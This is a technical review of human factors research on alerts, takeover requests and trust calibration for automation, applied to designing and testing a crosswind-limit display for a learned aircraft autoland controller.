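*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports the experiment closest to the landing example. It tested a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice, which shrinks the range of conditions in which an aircraft flies safely. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) had noted that pilots received no processed information about how much performance the aircraft had lost. In the experiment, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its continually updated confidence. Slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association,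 describe this confidence display as a trend showing the current value and its recent history.

Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This supports the earlier argument that an average success rate is a poor guide to a particular approach. However, a confidence display helps only where the confidence it shows is roughly right.

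### One signal or several stages

A car following a map can predict minutes ahead that it will leave the motorway, so it can prepare the driver gradually. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) compared a single-stage takeover request with a three-stage one in a driving simulator with 32 participants. The three stages were information, a warning and a command. The messages used speech, moving visuals or both.

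With the three-stage request, drivers looked at the road and took over sooner, needed less time to prepare, and were more aware of the traffic before they took control. They also reported more trust and a lower workload. Performance improved most for women and for drivers who did nothing until the command. More stages also mean more reminders, so repetition may explain part of the benefit.

These results apply to boundaries that the system can predict. The equivalent in landing is a wind that has been strengthening since the start of the descent. A sudden gust at 200 feet comes about 17 seconds before touchdown, which is too late for three messages.

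Alert levels can also express doubt instead of time remaining. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to hold a cursor on a target with a joystick, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come within 3 miles. The pilots had an imperfect alert to help them watch for traffic. One version of the alert had two levels, silence and "conflict", and the other added "traffic" for borderline cases.

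In two experiments with twelve pilots each, adding an intermediate alert level did not improve the pilots' detection of conflicts. In the first experiment, their tracking was about 7% worse with the extra level. Pilots responded faster with it when tracking was easy but slower when tracking was hard. An intermediate alert like this gives a busy pilot another decision to make, whereas the first stage of a motorway-exit request only announces something that will certainly happen. An amber cockpit alert should therefore refer to a measured quantity that is approaching a limit and avoid wording such as "possible problem".

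### Naming the cause, the action or both

A message that gives only the reason for a handover may not get the operator to act. In *Human Machine Interface with Driver in Highly Automated Driving (Fourth Report)*, Ohtani, Egami and colleagues (2021) compared five visual messages in a simulator with 30 drivers. The drivers were busy with another task when the car reached the end of its operational design domain, and they had 15 seconds to respond. The messages were a picture alone, "Please Take-Over", "Highway Exit", "Automated Drive OFF", and "Automated Drive OFF" combined with "Please Take-over".

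Drivers who saw only the picture or "Highway Exit" stayed absorbed in their other task, and their cars drifted further sideways. "Highway Exit" was accurate, but drivers had to work out for themselves that the automation was about to stop. "Crosswind 22" has the same weakness, since a crew could read it as weather information.

Telling operators the reason for an instruction has a different benefit. In *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an automated car that could not handle curves with a radius below 230 metres or visibility below 40 metres. All 45 drivers read these limits in a manual, then drove 13 scenarios. Many scenarios had both fog and a curve, so it was often unclear which had triggered a request to intervene.

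One group of 15 heard only "Take over!" A second group also heard the cause, such as "Thick fog, take over!" A third group heard the same message as the second and, 5 seconds after switching the automation back on, a 10-second explanation of why the car could not handle the situation. They heard eight explanations, one for each request. In the fourteenth scenario, the takeover request failed as the car approached a sharp curve. The automation switched off silently, and a driver who did nothing would hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later.

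| Message | Median knowledge score, out of 13 | Took over before the automation switched off | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 9 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Cause and action | 12 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Cause and action, with the reason afterwards | 13 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Naming the cause improved drivers' knowledge of the limits but made almost no difference when the request failed, whereas the later explanation made a large difference. An exact test comparing only the second and third groups gives p = 0.03 for early takeovers and 0.08 for collisions, so the evidence is stronger for the effect on early takeovers. Reported workload didn't differ between the groups.

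The test setup was favourable. The failed request came on a clear road with a 150-metre curve, four scenarios after the same conditions had produced a request. A road sign gave the curve's radius, and the drivers had no other task. A landing crew, by contrast, would have to remember the explanation for months and would have no sign showing the crosswind.

*Enhancing the Driver's Comprehension of ADS's System Limitations* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller experiment by the same team, in which 17 drivers took part and only the first two messages were compared. The median knowledge score was 8 for drivers whose message left out the cause and 12 for those whose message included it. When the request failed, four of the eight drivers who hadn't been given the cause collided, as did three of the nine who had, which is no clear difference. Both studies suggest that developers should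 name the cause in the alert mainly to teach operators about the limit, and save the full explanation until operators have time to listen.

Instructions also carry a risk. In a study of an icing aid for pilots, Sarter and colleagues compared a status display, which describes the situation, with a command display, which tells the pilot what to do. Both displays helped when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the command display or in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and colleagues therefore prefer status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

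For the landing controller, an unnecessary go-around does little harm at height, but a sudden takeover near the ground is risky. The display can therefore command a go-around while the aircraft is high enough for one, but near the ground it should describe the situation instead.

### Sight, sound, speech or touch

In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, pilots received alerts either as a synthesised voice or as a coloured border around the traffic display, which they could see without looking away from the tracking task. In the first experiment, the voice made them better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic and had no effect on tracking. In the second, which had more alerts, they responded faster to the voice than to the border (8.9 seconds versus 9.5) but tracked about 5% worse with the voice, though neither difference quite reached significance. Sound seems to help most when alerts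 are infrequent.

A spoken alert can state a cause, but this takes time. In Matsuo and colleagues' experiments, the voice said everything twice, so the plain request lasted 2 seconds and the one with a cause lasted 4. A landing aircraft descends 47 feet in 4 seconds, so a spoken alert should give the action first and say it once. Matsuo and colleagues put the cause first and did not compare the two orders in either experiment.

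Reviewing earlier work, Matsuo and colleagues report that drivers respond faster to requests made by sound or touch than to purely visual ones. Adding speech to a beep made the request more pleasant but didn't speed up the response. Touch is less suited to explanation. A steering wheel that changed shape to suggest a direction reassured drivers about decisions they had already made, but did little to help them decide. Many aircraft already shake the control column to warn of a stall, so another vibration could confuse pilots.

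Newer cockpit research explores whether the medium should depend on the pilot. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested eight pilots in a virtual-reality cockpit with a checklist alone, with guidance in a randomly chosen form, and with guidance whose form adapted to the pilot. The pilots' task was to follow a checklist, so the experiment can't show how best to present a limit, and it doesn't replicate McGuirl and Sarter's result.

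Where a message appears affects whether pilots act on it. In *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts*, pilots described times when two cockpit sources disagreed, typically about the weather. Usually one was a certified panel instrument and the other an uncertified tablet app. Most pilots trusted and followed the certified instrument. If an airline put envelope status on a tablet while the panel still showed a normal autoland label, many crews would probably believe the panel.

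### Always visible or only near the limit

Some designers argue for display by exception, which shows information only when the automation fails and needs attention, because they worry that a constant display would distract people from their main task. Seppelt and Lee tested this concern by asking drivers questions about restaurants during the drives. Drivers with the continuous display answered faster, in 2.9 seconds instead of 4.1 in rain and 3.2 instead of 4.5 in traffic, although the difference in traffic wasn't quite significant. Their answers were no less accurate, and their braking didn't suffer.

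Kunze and colleagues found the opposite effect with their heartbeat display, which increased drivers' workload and interfered with their search for targets on a tablet. The difference may come from the tasks. Seppelt and Lee's drivers listened and spoke, which left their eyes free for the display, while Kunze and colleagues' drivers needed their eyes for the search. A crew on approach has to look at the runway and the instruments, so its situation is more like that of Kunze and colleagues' drivers.

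Kunze (2017), in *Enhancing driving safety and user experience*, pointed out that a driver has to keep glancing at such a display and may miss a change between glances. The NDIA slides describe a 2020 study by Okamura and Yamada that favoured giving a cue only when the user's trust clearly needs correcting. Any type of cue in that study worked better than none. An automatic landing lasts only a minute or two, which is probably too short for a system to work out whether the crew trusts it too much.

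A reasonable compromise is to show the margin on a small scale beside the wind reading, which pilots already check, and to add stronger signals only near the limit. Crews can see how the margin changes on ordinary approaches, but they don't have to keep watching the scale because the signals will alert them.

### How false alarms and misses change reliance

Researchers use "compliance" to mean that operators act on an alert, and "reliance" to mean that they trust all is well when there is no alert. False alarms should reduce compliance, and missed events should reduce reliance.

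Wickens and Colcombe examined both by changing the alert's threshold between experiments. In the first, the two-level alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses among 80 aircraft. In the second, with different pilots, it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The second group did better at both tasks despite the extra false alarms. Their tracking error was about 11% lower, probably because pilots who expected few misses spent less time checking the traffic themselves. They were also better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, scoring 3.38 compared with the first group's 1.89 on a scale where 0 is guessing. Wickens and Colcombe can't fully explain why this improvement was so large.

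The evidence for a cry-wolf effect was mixed. Responses were about a second slower in the second experiment, but only when tracking was easy or the alert had three levels. The paper's summary reports that compliance fell, but its analysis of response times shows that compliance rose with the two-level alert.

Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers are right to accept more false alarms to reduce misses, but they warn against going much further. About 70% of the alerts in their second experiment were correct, and the pilots received dozens in 15 minutes. In the earlier base-rate example, only about a third of the landing monitor's alerts were correct, and a pilot who makes ten landings a month would get an alert about every seven months. No experiment described here tested alerts so rare and so often wrong.

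A missed alert is more dangerous when the operator treats silence as proof of safety. When the takeover request failed in Matsuo and colleagues' 2026 experiment, 14 of the 45 drivers collided. Most of the drivers who had heard explanations took over without a request, so better knowledge of the limits can partly compensate for alerts that a monitor misses.

Operators also take time to rely on a system again after it recovers. In Seppelt and Lee's simulator, drivers used the cruise control less while conditions were improving than they had while conditions had been worsening, even when it was failing no more severely. Similarly, a crew that gets an alert on one windy approach may avoid automatic landing on the next, even when the wind is acceptable. Showing the crew how far the wind is now from the limit gives them a reason to use automatic landing again.

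### Rationing alarms

A competition in 2021 treated the operator's attention as a limited supply. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, asked entrants to build software agents that could run a simulated electricity network and raise an alarm when they were likely to fail. Each alarm used up part of an attention budget α:

α(t + 1) = α(t) − 1 after an alarm

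α(t + 1) = α(t) + 1.5/288 otherwise, up to a maximum of 3

where t counts steps of 5 minutes. A full budget allowed three alarms in a row, and each took 16 hours to earn back. With less than 1 left, an agent couldn't raise an alarm at all.

An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. The organisers reasoned that a later alarm would leave a person no time to study the problem, and that an earlier one would be too vague. Agents also had to identify which of three regions was affected, and lost points if they were wrong.

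The two best agents each kept the network running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. In the eight that ended in a blackout, the winner gave a valid alarm in five and the runner-up in four. The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day. At that rate, an operator would have received about 70 during the 16 weeks without a blackout. The published scores imply that eight of the nine valid alarms named the wrong region, so a design that names a cause also needs tests of how often the cause is right.

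The organisers' trials showed that an alarm rule has to suit the controller it supervises. A simple rule based on overloaded lines gave successful alarms in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that took no action. For an agent that could often fix overloads, the same rule succeeded in only 10, because it used up alarm budget on problems the agent then solved. Retraining the landing controller could likewise make its alert thresholds unsuitable.

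No people took part as operators, so the budget is an assumption about human attention, not a measurement of it. Agents that ran out of budget also could not send alarms that might have been useful, which would be unacceptable on final approach. Developers of the landing controller could still use a budget as a design target for minor alerts, such as at most one amber message in 20 landings, and leave urgent alerts unrestricted.

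### A display for the landing controller

The display has five states. (All thresholds are illustrative.)

| State | Trigger | Signal | Action above 150 ft | Action below 150 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within limits | All readings are current and inside the limits | Pointer on a crosswind scale marked at 20 knots | Continue and watch for drift | Same |
| Near limit | 4-second average crosswind above 15 knots, or reported visibility of 7 km | Amber "CROSSWIND 16, LIMIT 20"; no sound | Continue and review the go-around | Continue and watch for drift |
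| Outside limits | 10-second average crosswind above 20 knots, reported visibility below 7 km, or low output confidence | Red text and a voice: "Go around, crosswind" | Go around | Down to 50 ft, check thrust and climb as the system goes around; below 50 ft, go around only if the aircraft drifts |
| Limits unknown | A reading is missing or too old | Amber "LIMITS NOT CHECKED: WIND"; one chime | Ask for a new reading; go around if there is none by 500 ft | Continue and watch for drift |
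| Monitor failed | Display receives no update for 2 seconds | Amber "LIMIT MONITOR FAILED"; two chimes | Go around | Continue and watch for drift; the automatic go-around is unavailable |

Any of the last three states prevents the crew from engaging the autoland. The crew still has to apply the sun-visor rule without help from the display.

If the crosswind strengthens by half a knot per second, its 4-second average lags by 1 knot, so the amber message appears at a true 16 knots, 8 seconds before the wind reaches the limit. The 10-second average lags by 2.5 knots, so the red alert comes at a true 22.5 knots, 13 seconds after the amber message and just below the 23 knots that the tests support in good visibility. This design omits the earlier example's 2-second confirmation, which would delay the red alert to 23.5 knots. Hysteresis can still keep both alerts from flickering.

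After a sudden jump from 14 to 24 knots, the amber message appears within half a second and the red alert after 6 seconds. The short average will also produce some false amber messages, which is one reason to keep them silent. If 4% of approaches have crosswinds above 15 knots, a pilot who makes ten landings a month will see an amber message every two or three months.

The red alert has to change with height. From 150 to 50 feet, the voice should announce "Going around, crosswind", because the system has already begun the go-around. Below 50 feet, the voice should stay silent while the screen shows "WATCH DRIFT", since a spoken "go around" would contradict the procedure. If low confidence triggered the alert, the message should give that as the cause instead of the wind. Once the aircraft is climbing and the crew has time to read, the display can add the reason: "Crosswind reached 22 knots.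 Above 20, the aircraft may drift and correct late."

"Limits unknown" and "monitor failed" need separate messages because a new wind report can fix the first but not the second. A monitor that has stopped can't report its own failure, so the display needs an independent timer. The monitor sends the display a new number every half second, and the display shows the failure message when the numbers stop arriving. The display should also remove the crosswind pointer, since a frozen pointer looks like a steady wind. A monitor can also keep running but always give the result "inside", which the timer would not detect. To catch this, the system can send the monitor a false 30-knot crosswind reading before each approach and check that the result is no longer "inside".

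| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Continuous crosswind scale | Experiment with drivers (Seppelt and Lee) |
| Scale always visible, but small | Judgement; experiments disagree about workload |
| Amber stage before red | Experiment with drivers for planned exits (*When there is no rush to take over*); judgement for changing wind |
| Action included in the red alert | Experiment with drivers (Ohtani and colleagues) |
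| Cause named, with the reason afterwards | Experiment with drivers (Matsuo and colleagues) |
| Action before cause | Judgement |
| Voice for the red alert | Experiment with student pilots (Wickens and Colcombe) |
| No sound for amber | Judgement |
| Display in the certified panel | Pilots' own accounts |
| Thresholds, lead times and actions | Judgement, supported by calculation |
| Separate message for a failed monitor | Judgement |
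| No confidence percentage | Judgement, despite an experiment with pilots (McGuirl and Sarter) |

The last choice is the easiest to challenge, because it omits the only feature here that instructor pilots tested with a neural network. Those pilots could try one response to the ice, watch the confidence and then change their minds. A landing crew has little time for that, and a high confidence percentage would be falsely reassuring in conditions where the controller performs poorly. If the developers can show that the confidence is calibrated in real haze, they should try a trend display with pilots, at least for the part of the approach above 500 feet.

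## Testing whether operators anticipate behaviour near the boundary

Most features of the landing controller's display come from experiments with drivers, and no pilot has flown with the display. Its developers still have to find out whether it helps crews anticipate the controller's behaviour before a warning sounds. Many studies of automation do not measure this kind of anticipation.

### What each outcome measures

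| Outcome | Measure for the landing controller | How a good score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the limits | "What is the crosswind limit?" | The pilot knows the number but doesn't recognise the situation |
| Trust rating | "How much do you trust the autoland, from 1 to 7?" | The trust may be misplaced |
| Reaction to a warning | Seconds from the red alert to the go-around | The alert may have come as a complete surprise |
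| Prediction of the next action | "Will the aircraft drift more than 5 metres?" | The pilot may predict drift every time |
| Intervention before a warning | Go-around before any alert | The pilot may go around every time |

Only prediction and early intervention measure anticipation, because the pilot has to answer or act before an alert or the aircraft's movement reveals the problem. Both measures also need a count of mistakes in safe conditions, because otherwise the pilot who predicts failure or intervenes most often will score best.

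Recall is related to performance but can't replace it as a measure. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* (2020) compared 39 drivers who knew the limits of adaptive cruise control well (93% on a test) with 39 who didn't (66%). In three simulated events, the cruise control failed to respond to a hazard. The better-informed drivers were more likely to switch it off for a slow motorcycle, but no more likely to do so for roadworks or a car off to one side. Among drivers who switched it off, the better-informed group acted sooner and kept further from the hazard. The study used a screening questionnaire to assign drivers to groups, so earlier experience may explain part of the difference.

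Operators can also watch a hazard without anticipating how the controller will behave. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers supervised a highly reliable system on a test track for 30 minutes. The car ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking at the object, even though the researchers had tried reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits. Those drivers apparently expected their car to handle it.

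Ratings of trust or confidence can fail to show a benefit, or suggest one that doesn't exist. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, asked 155 people online to get a simulated robot past craters, either by driving it or by letting it drive itself. Fewer tasks ended in failure when the screen showed the robot's confidence before each task, partly because people abandoned more of them. Trust ratings did not rise significantly. The reverse happened in *ACTER* (2024), which showed people how a learned driving policy could have avoided a crash. Compared with a less specific explanation, this made them more confident but no better at finding and correcting the mistake. The two groups corrected only about 17% and 18.5% of failures.

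### The Toronto study of anticipation

The most relevant experiment on displays comes from the University of Toronto. He, Kanaan and Donmez, in *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, tested 24 novice and 24 experienced drivers in a simulator. The simulated car had lane keeping and an adaptive cruise control that could brake at no more than 0.3 g. Each driver used one of three displays:

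- The baseline display showed only whether the automation was on.
- The capability display added up to four bars, drawn on the road ahead, that showed how hard the next car could brake before the cruise control would be unable to cope. When it couldn't cope, the bars turned red, a brake symbol appeared and the car beeped.
- The traffic display had all of this and a small diagram of the surrounding vehicles, their possible paths and any conflicts between them.

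Every driver met eight situations that a careful observer could see developing. In one, a truck slowed in the right-hand lane and the car behind it closed in, which suggested that the car might pull out in front of the driver. The car's turn signal marked the start of the event. In four situations, the driver had to intervene to avoid a collision, while the automation could handle the other four. Drivers could also do a word-matching task on a touchscreen whenever they chose.

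The researchers counted two kinds of anticipation. A pre-event action was a control input before the event began, such as braking or lowering the set speed. Pre-event preparation was a visible movement towards making such an input, such as moving a foot to the brake pedal. The movement didn't count if the driver had not looked at any of the cues. Three raters judged the videos independently and then resolved their disagreements.

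Drivers with the capability display took no pre-event action in any of their 128 situations. When preparation was also counted as anticipation, the odds of anticipating an event were 2.58 times as high with the traffic display as with the baseline display, and 3.79 times as high with the baseline display as with the capability display. For illustration, if drivers with the baseline display had anticipated 30% of events, those with the traffic display would have anticipated about 53% and those with the capability display about 10%. The traffic display's advantage over the baseline was mostly in preparation, since the two did not differ significantly in pre-event actions.

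The drivers' gaze fits this pattern. Those with the capability display were the slowest to look at the cues and spent the least time looking at them. After the first cue appeared, they also spent the most time looking at the touchscreen.

Yet the capability display made driving safer when drivers had to intervene. Drivers who had it kept a longer minimum gap to the vehicle ahead than the baseline group, although those with the traffic display kept a longer gap still. The capability display also raised drivers' trust ratings by 1.59 points over the baseline on a seven-point scale, while the traffic display raised them by 0.94. Measuring only trust and safety in critical events would have made the capability display look successful without revealing its effect on anticipation.

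The experiment provides less evidence about whether drivers anticipated the automation's behaviour. Drivers were not significantly more likely to act or prepare in situations that exceeded the automation's ability than in those it could handle, and this didn't depend significantly on the display. They anticipated that another vehicle would move or brake, but there is no evidence that they knew whether their own car could handle it. However, the two versions of a situation looked alike. In the truck example, the truck began to slow when it was 79 metres ahead in one version and 92 metres ahead in the other.

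The design also can't show which part of the capability display discouraged anticipation, because the bars always came with the warning. The warnings never failed, and the researchers had told drivers to take over only when necessary, so waiting for the beep was sensible. The traffic display marked conflicts on its diagram, so drivers had less to predict themselves.

These results are a reason to worry about the landing display, which also combines a continuous margin with an alert. A crew might stop thinking about the wind and wait for the red text. The closest equivalent to the traffic diagram would be information about the wind further down the approach, such as reports from aircraft that have just landed.

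### The Tsukuba study of failures and ODD exits

A car that reaches the edge of its ODD can often keep driving for a few seconds, but one that fails suddenly cannot. In the University of Tsukuba thesis *Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Yao (2021) compared these two cases with 32 drivers aged 21 to 35. The drivers played Tetris while a simulated car drove itself at 80 km/h towards fog, a choice of routes or a closed lane. The car beeped seven seconds before each of these. The automation switched off with the beep for one group but stayed on for a while for the other, so that those drivers could prepare before taking over.

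| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter after a sudden failure (p < 0.001) |
| Maximum braking | No significant difference (p = 0.63) |
| Maximum acceleration along the road | No significant difference (p = 0.91) |
| Maximum steering angle | Larger after a sudden failure (p = 0.009) |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | Larger after a sudden failure (p = 0.045) |

Drivers reacted faster to a sudden failure but steered less smoothly. A short reaction time may therefore mean only that the driver had to grab the wheel because nobody was steering. This supports keeping the landing controller active while the crew prepares to take over, if the controller can still fly safely.

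The experiment doesn't measure anticipation. Every measure begins with the beep, the drivers were busy playing Tetris until then, and Yao varied the timing of the events so that drivers could not predict them. These choices suit a study of takeovers. To study anticipation with the same scenarios, researchers could have drivers watch the road, leave out the beep on some drives, and record whether anyone takes control when the fog comes into view.

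### The nearest evidence for learned controllers

No published experiment appears to have shown operators the ODD or training coverage of a real learned controller and then measured their predictions of its behaviour near the boundary. The nearest studies each lack at least one important part of that test.

Menkes and colleagues come closest to testing this, because people who watched their policy summaries had to choose where to take over before the simulated car went wrong. The main policy was learned, but the researchers deliberately built in the car's weakness, so it didn't come from a gap in the training data. Only five of the ten questions had a right answer, and a guess would be right half the time. Such a test shows whether people can tell a bad region from a good one, but gives little evidence of how precisely they can locate the boundary between them.

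*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a similar task, which imitates a controller meeting states outside its training. Thirteen graduate students had to find the event that switched a simulated car to an out-of-control policy. Eight used an interactive explanation tool and five watched selected videos, too few for a reliable comparison. The trigger was also one the researchers had built in.

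*RACCER* (2023) measured prediction more directly. People saw ten game states with an explanation of the learned agent's choice in each, then predicted the agent's action in ten test states without explanations. Developers could copy this procedure, but they would have to choose test states from both sides of a boundary.

Studies of machines that estimate their own competence mostly measure reliance. The robot in the experiment by Conlon and colleagues followed a policy calculated from a known map, so it had no training data to describe. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* goes further by updating the confidence report while the robot works, as a live margin would, but it offers only a proof-of-concept demonstration with a human supervisor.

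### A test for the landing controller

The developers can run the missing experiment in a flight simulator, with the real controller flying the approaches. They divide pilots at random into four groups. (All the figures in this test are illustrative.)

- The first group learns how to operate the autoland but hears nothing about its limits.
- The second also reads the written statement for crews.
- The third studies a map of crosswind and visibility, shaded by the number of training landings.
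- The fourth has the live crosswind scale in the cockpit.

All four groups get the same red alert, so the alert can't explain differences between them. The map leaves out test results because including them would make it impossible to tell whether pilots had learned from the results or from the training coverage. The first group is essential because information about limits can do harm. In *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system*, drivers who had learned about limitations took over more slowly than drivers with no training.

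The developers run the controller over a grid of conditions to place the scenarios. Chandra Shekar and colleagues define a boundary on such a grid as the accepted points that have a rejected neighbour along some axis. Each of these points can serve as a "just inside" scenario, and its rejected neighbour as "just outside". If the grid spaces crosswinds 6 knots apart, the pair at 9 kilometres visibility is 18 and 24 knots. The 6-knot spacing also skips the range from 20 to 23 knots, where the manual forbids landings that the controller would probably make.

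| Position | Crosswind | Visibility | Training data | Right prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well inside | 6 kt | 9 km | Dense | Stays near the centreline |
| Just inside | 18 kt | 9 km | Sparse | Stays near the centreline |
| Just outside | 24 kt | 9 km | None | Drifts |
| Far outside | 30 kt | 9 km | None | Drifts |
| Outside in combination | 18 kt | 3 km | Sparse | Drifts |
| Weak spot | 6 kt | 5 km | Dense | Drifts |

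A pilot who reads the training map as showing where the controller is safe will mispredict its behaviour both on the 18-knot approach in clear air and at the weak spot. Pilots using the written statement should predict both cases more accurately, which is a good reason to test the map before giving it to crews.

Every approach starts within the limits at 1,000 feet, because the system would not engage otherwise. The wind or haze then changes on the way down. All the pilots get the same wind speed and direction, and only the fourth group also sees the crosswind.

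On some approaches the simulator freezes at 400 feet, before any alert, and the pilot predicts whether the aircraft will drift more than 5 metres from the centreline. Pilots are asked about drift because failed landings may be uncommon even outside the envelope. If the controller lands safely nine times out of ten at 24 knots, predicting a safe landing is usually correct. The developers should run each scenario 200 times and use it only if at least 90% of the runs give the same answer about drift. If no scenario near the edge meets that threshold, they have to move the scenario further out, which makes the test easier.

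On the other approaches, the pilot can either let the landing continue or go around. Suppose each pilot flies 40 of these, 20 inside the envelope and 20 outside, and the monitor stays silent on 10 of the outside ones. The fourth group's crosswind scale keeps working on the silent approaches, so they test a missing alert rather than a frozen display. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* used similar short trials, in which drivers supervised 15-second simulated drives and pressed a paddle on the steering wheel when they wanted control.

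### Hits, false interventions and sensitivity

A hit is a go-around on an approach outside the envelope where the monitor gives no alert, started before the aircraft has visibly drifted, for example by more than 3 metres. A later go-around is a reaction to the drift, and the developers should count it separately. A false intervention is a go-around on an approach inside the envelope. Approaches outside the envelope with a working alert keep the monitor believable, but they don't count towards the hit rate, because the alert may come before the pilot has decided.

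If H is the share of silent outside approaches with a hit and F is the share of inside approaches with a false intervention, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve. This is sensitivity in the sense used in signal detection, the ability to tell the two kinds of approach apart. (In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate alone.) A pilot who goes around equally often on both sides of the boundary has a d′ of zero.

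| | Hits | False interventions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 6 of 10 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0.25 + 1.04 = 1.29 |
| Pilot B | 8 of 10 (80%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.84 + 0.13 = 0.97 |

Pilot B has more hits than pilot A because B goes around more often, but B is worse at recognising the boundary. If a display changed pilots like A into pilots like B, the change would look like an improvement in a study that reported only hits. When a pilot's rate is 0% or 100%, z is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of events and 1 to each total number of approaches.

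The formula also gives a d′ of only about 0.72 for the drivers studied by Zhang and colleagues. The drivers switched off lane keeping on 48% of drives with faded lane lines, but 22% also switched it off on a control road where it had no limitation. Even this d′ overstates how well they anticipated the limitation, because a driver who switched it off well after the lines had faded still counted as correct.

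### How many pilots the test needs

Suppose the developers want to detect a rise in correct predictions from 60% in one group to 75% in another. (Guessing would give 50%.) If each pilot makes one prediction, the number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.75 and p̄ is their average, 0.675. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is about 152 pilots per group, or 608 for all four.

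Each pilot can make several predictions, but they don't count as independent evidence, because a pilot who misunderstands the limit will get many of them wrong. If ρ is the correlation between two predictions by the same pilot and m is the number of predictions each pilot makes, then

pilots per group = 152 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

With ρ = 0.2, which is an assumption that the developers should check in a pilot study, the numbers are:

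| Predictions per pilot | Pilots per group | Pilots in four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 608 |
| 5 | 55 | 220 |
| 10 | 43 | 172 |
| 20 | 37 | 148 |
| 40 | 34 | 136 |

Most of the reduction in group size comes from each pilot's first ten predictions. With ρ at 0.2, each group needs at least about 31 pilots (152 × 0.2), however many predictions each pilot makes. With ten predictions each, a group would need only 16 pilots if ρ were zero, but all 152 if ρ were 1.

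Ignoring this correlation between results from the same participant makes findings look more certain than they are. Conlon and colleagues compared failure rates using a test that treats 904 tasks as independent, although each participant did about eight. The Toronto researchers allowed for repeated measures, but they had only 16 drivers per display, with eight situations each. Assuming the same correlation, a study of that size would detect a rise from 60% to 75% only about 38% of the time.

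Comparing each of the three informed groups with the uninformed one requires more pilots. If the developers divide the 5% significance level by three to account for the multiple comparisons, they need 203 pilots per group with one prediction each, or 57 with ten predictions each. They can't reduce the number of pilots by putting the same people through all four conditions, because someone who has read the limits in one condition will still remember them in the next.

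The scenarios, like the pilots, are a sample. Ten predictions about the same 18-knot approach provide little evidence of how well pilots anticipate behaviour elsewhere near the boundary, so the developers should vary the scenarios and use a statistical model that accounts for differences between scenarios as well as between pilots. They should also withhold the outcomes until pilots have made all their predictions, or later predictions will partly reflect what pilots learned during the test.

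### Threats to validity

Nearly all the evidence on anticipation comes from drivers. Pilots follow written procedures and usually work in pairs, so they may do better with a written limit than drivers, but they have less time to respond near the ground. Recruiting 172 pilots would be expensive, so the developers could use other volunteers to improve the questions and the map, but they would still need to test the final version with pilots.

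Scripted automation is a poor substitute for a learned controller when testing how well operators predict its boundary. The Toronto cruise control had a fixed braking limit, which a driver can learn as one rule. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* used automation that replayed steering recorded from a practised driver, and in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues the features never failed. None of these systems had the holes and interactions found in learned controllers. People will probably be worse at predicting such an irregular boundary, so results from scripted systems may overstate how well operators can anticipate a learned controller's behaviour.

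Another problem is that the Toronto session lasted only about two and a half hours, including practice, whereas a pilot may go months without meeting a limit. In a separate experiment, Yao found that drivers generally kept the benefits of takeover training for a week. In AAA's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022), drivers came to a simulator six months after joining the study and met situations that could exceed their cruise control's ability. The developers of the landing controller could repeat the test with the same pilots after six months, without letting them reread the limits.

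Finally, people who take part in an experiment about automation expect it to fail. The situations in the Toronto drives came only two and a half to four minutes apart on average, and half of the approaches in the test proposed here end up outside the envelope. Pilots in the proposed test will be far more alert than on a routine flight. The developers can reduce this problem by starting with a long run of normal landings, as Victor and colleagues did with 30 minutes of uneventful driving, and then including one unannounced approach that ends up outside the envelope with the monitor silent. That approach gives the most realistic measure of anticipation in the experiment, but each pilot can provide it only once, so analysing it alone again requires about 152 pilots per group.
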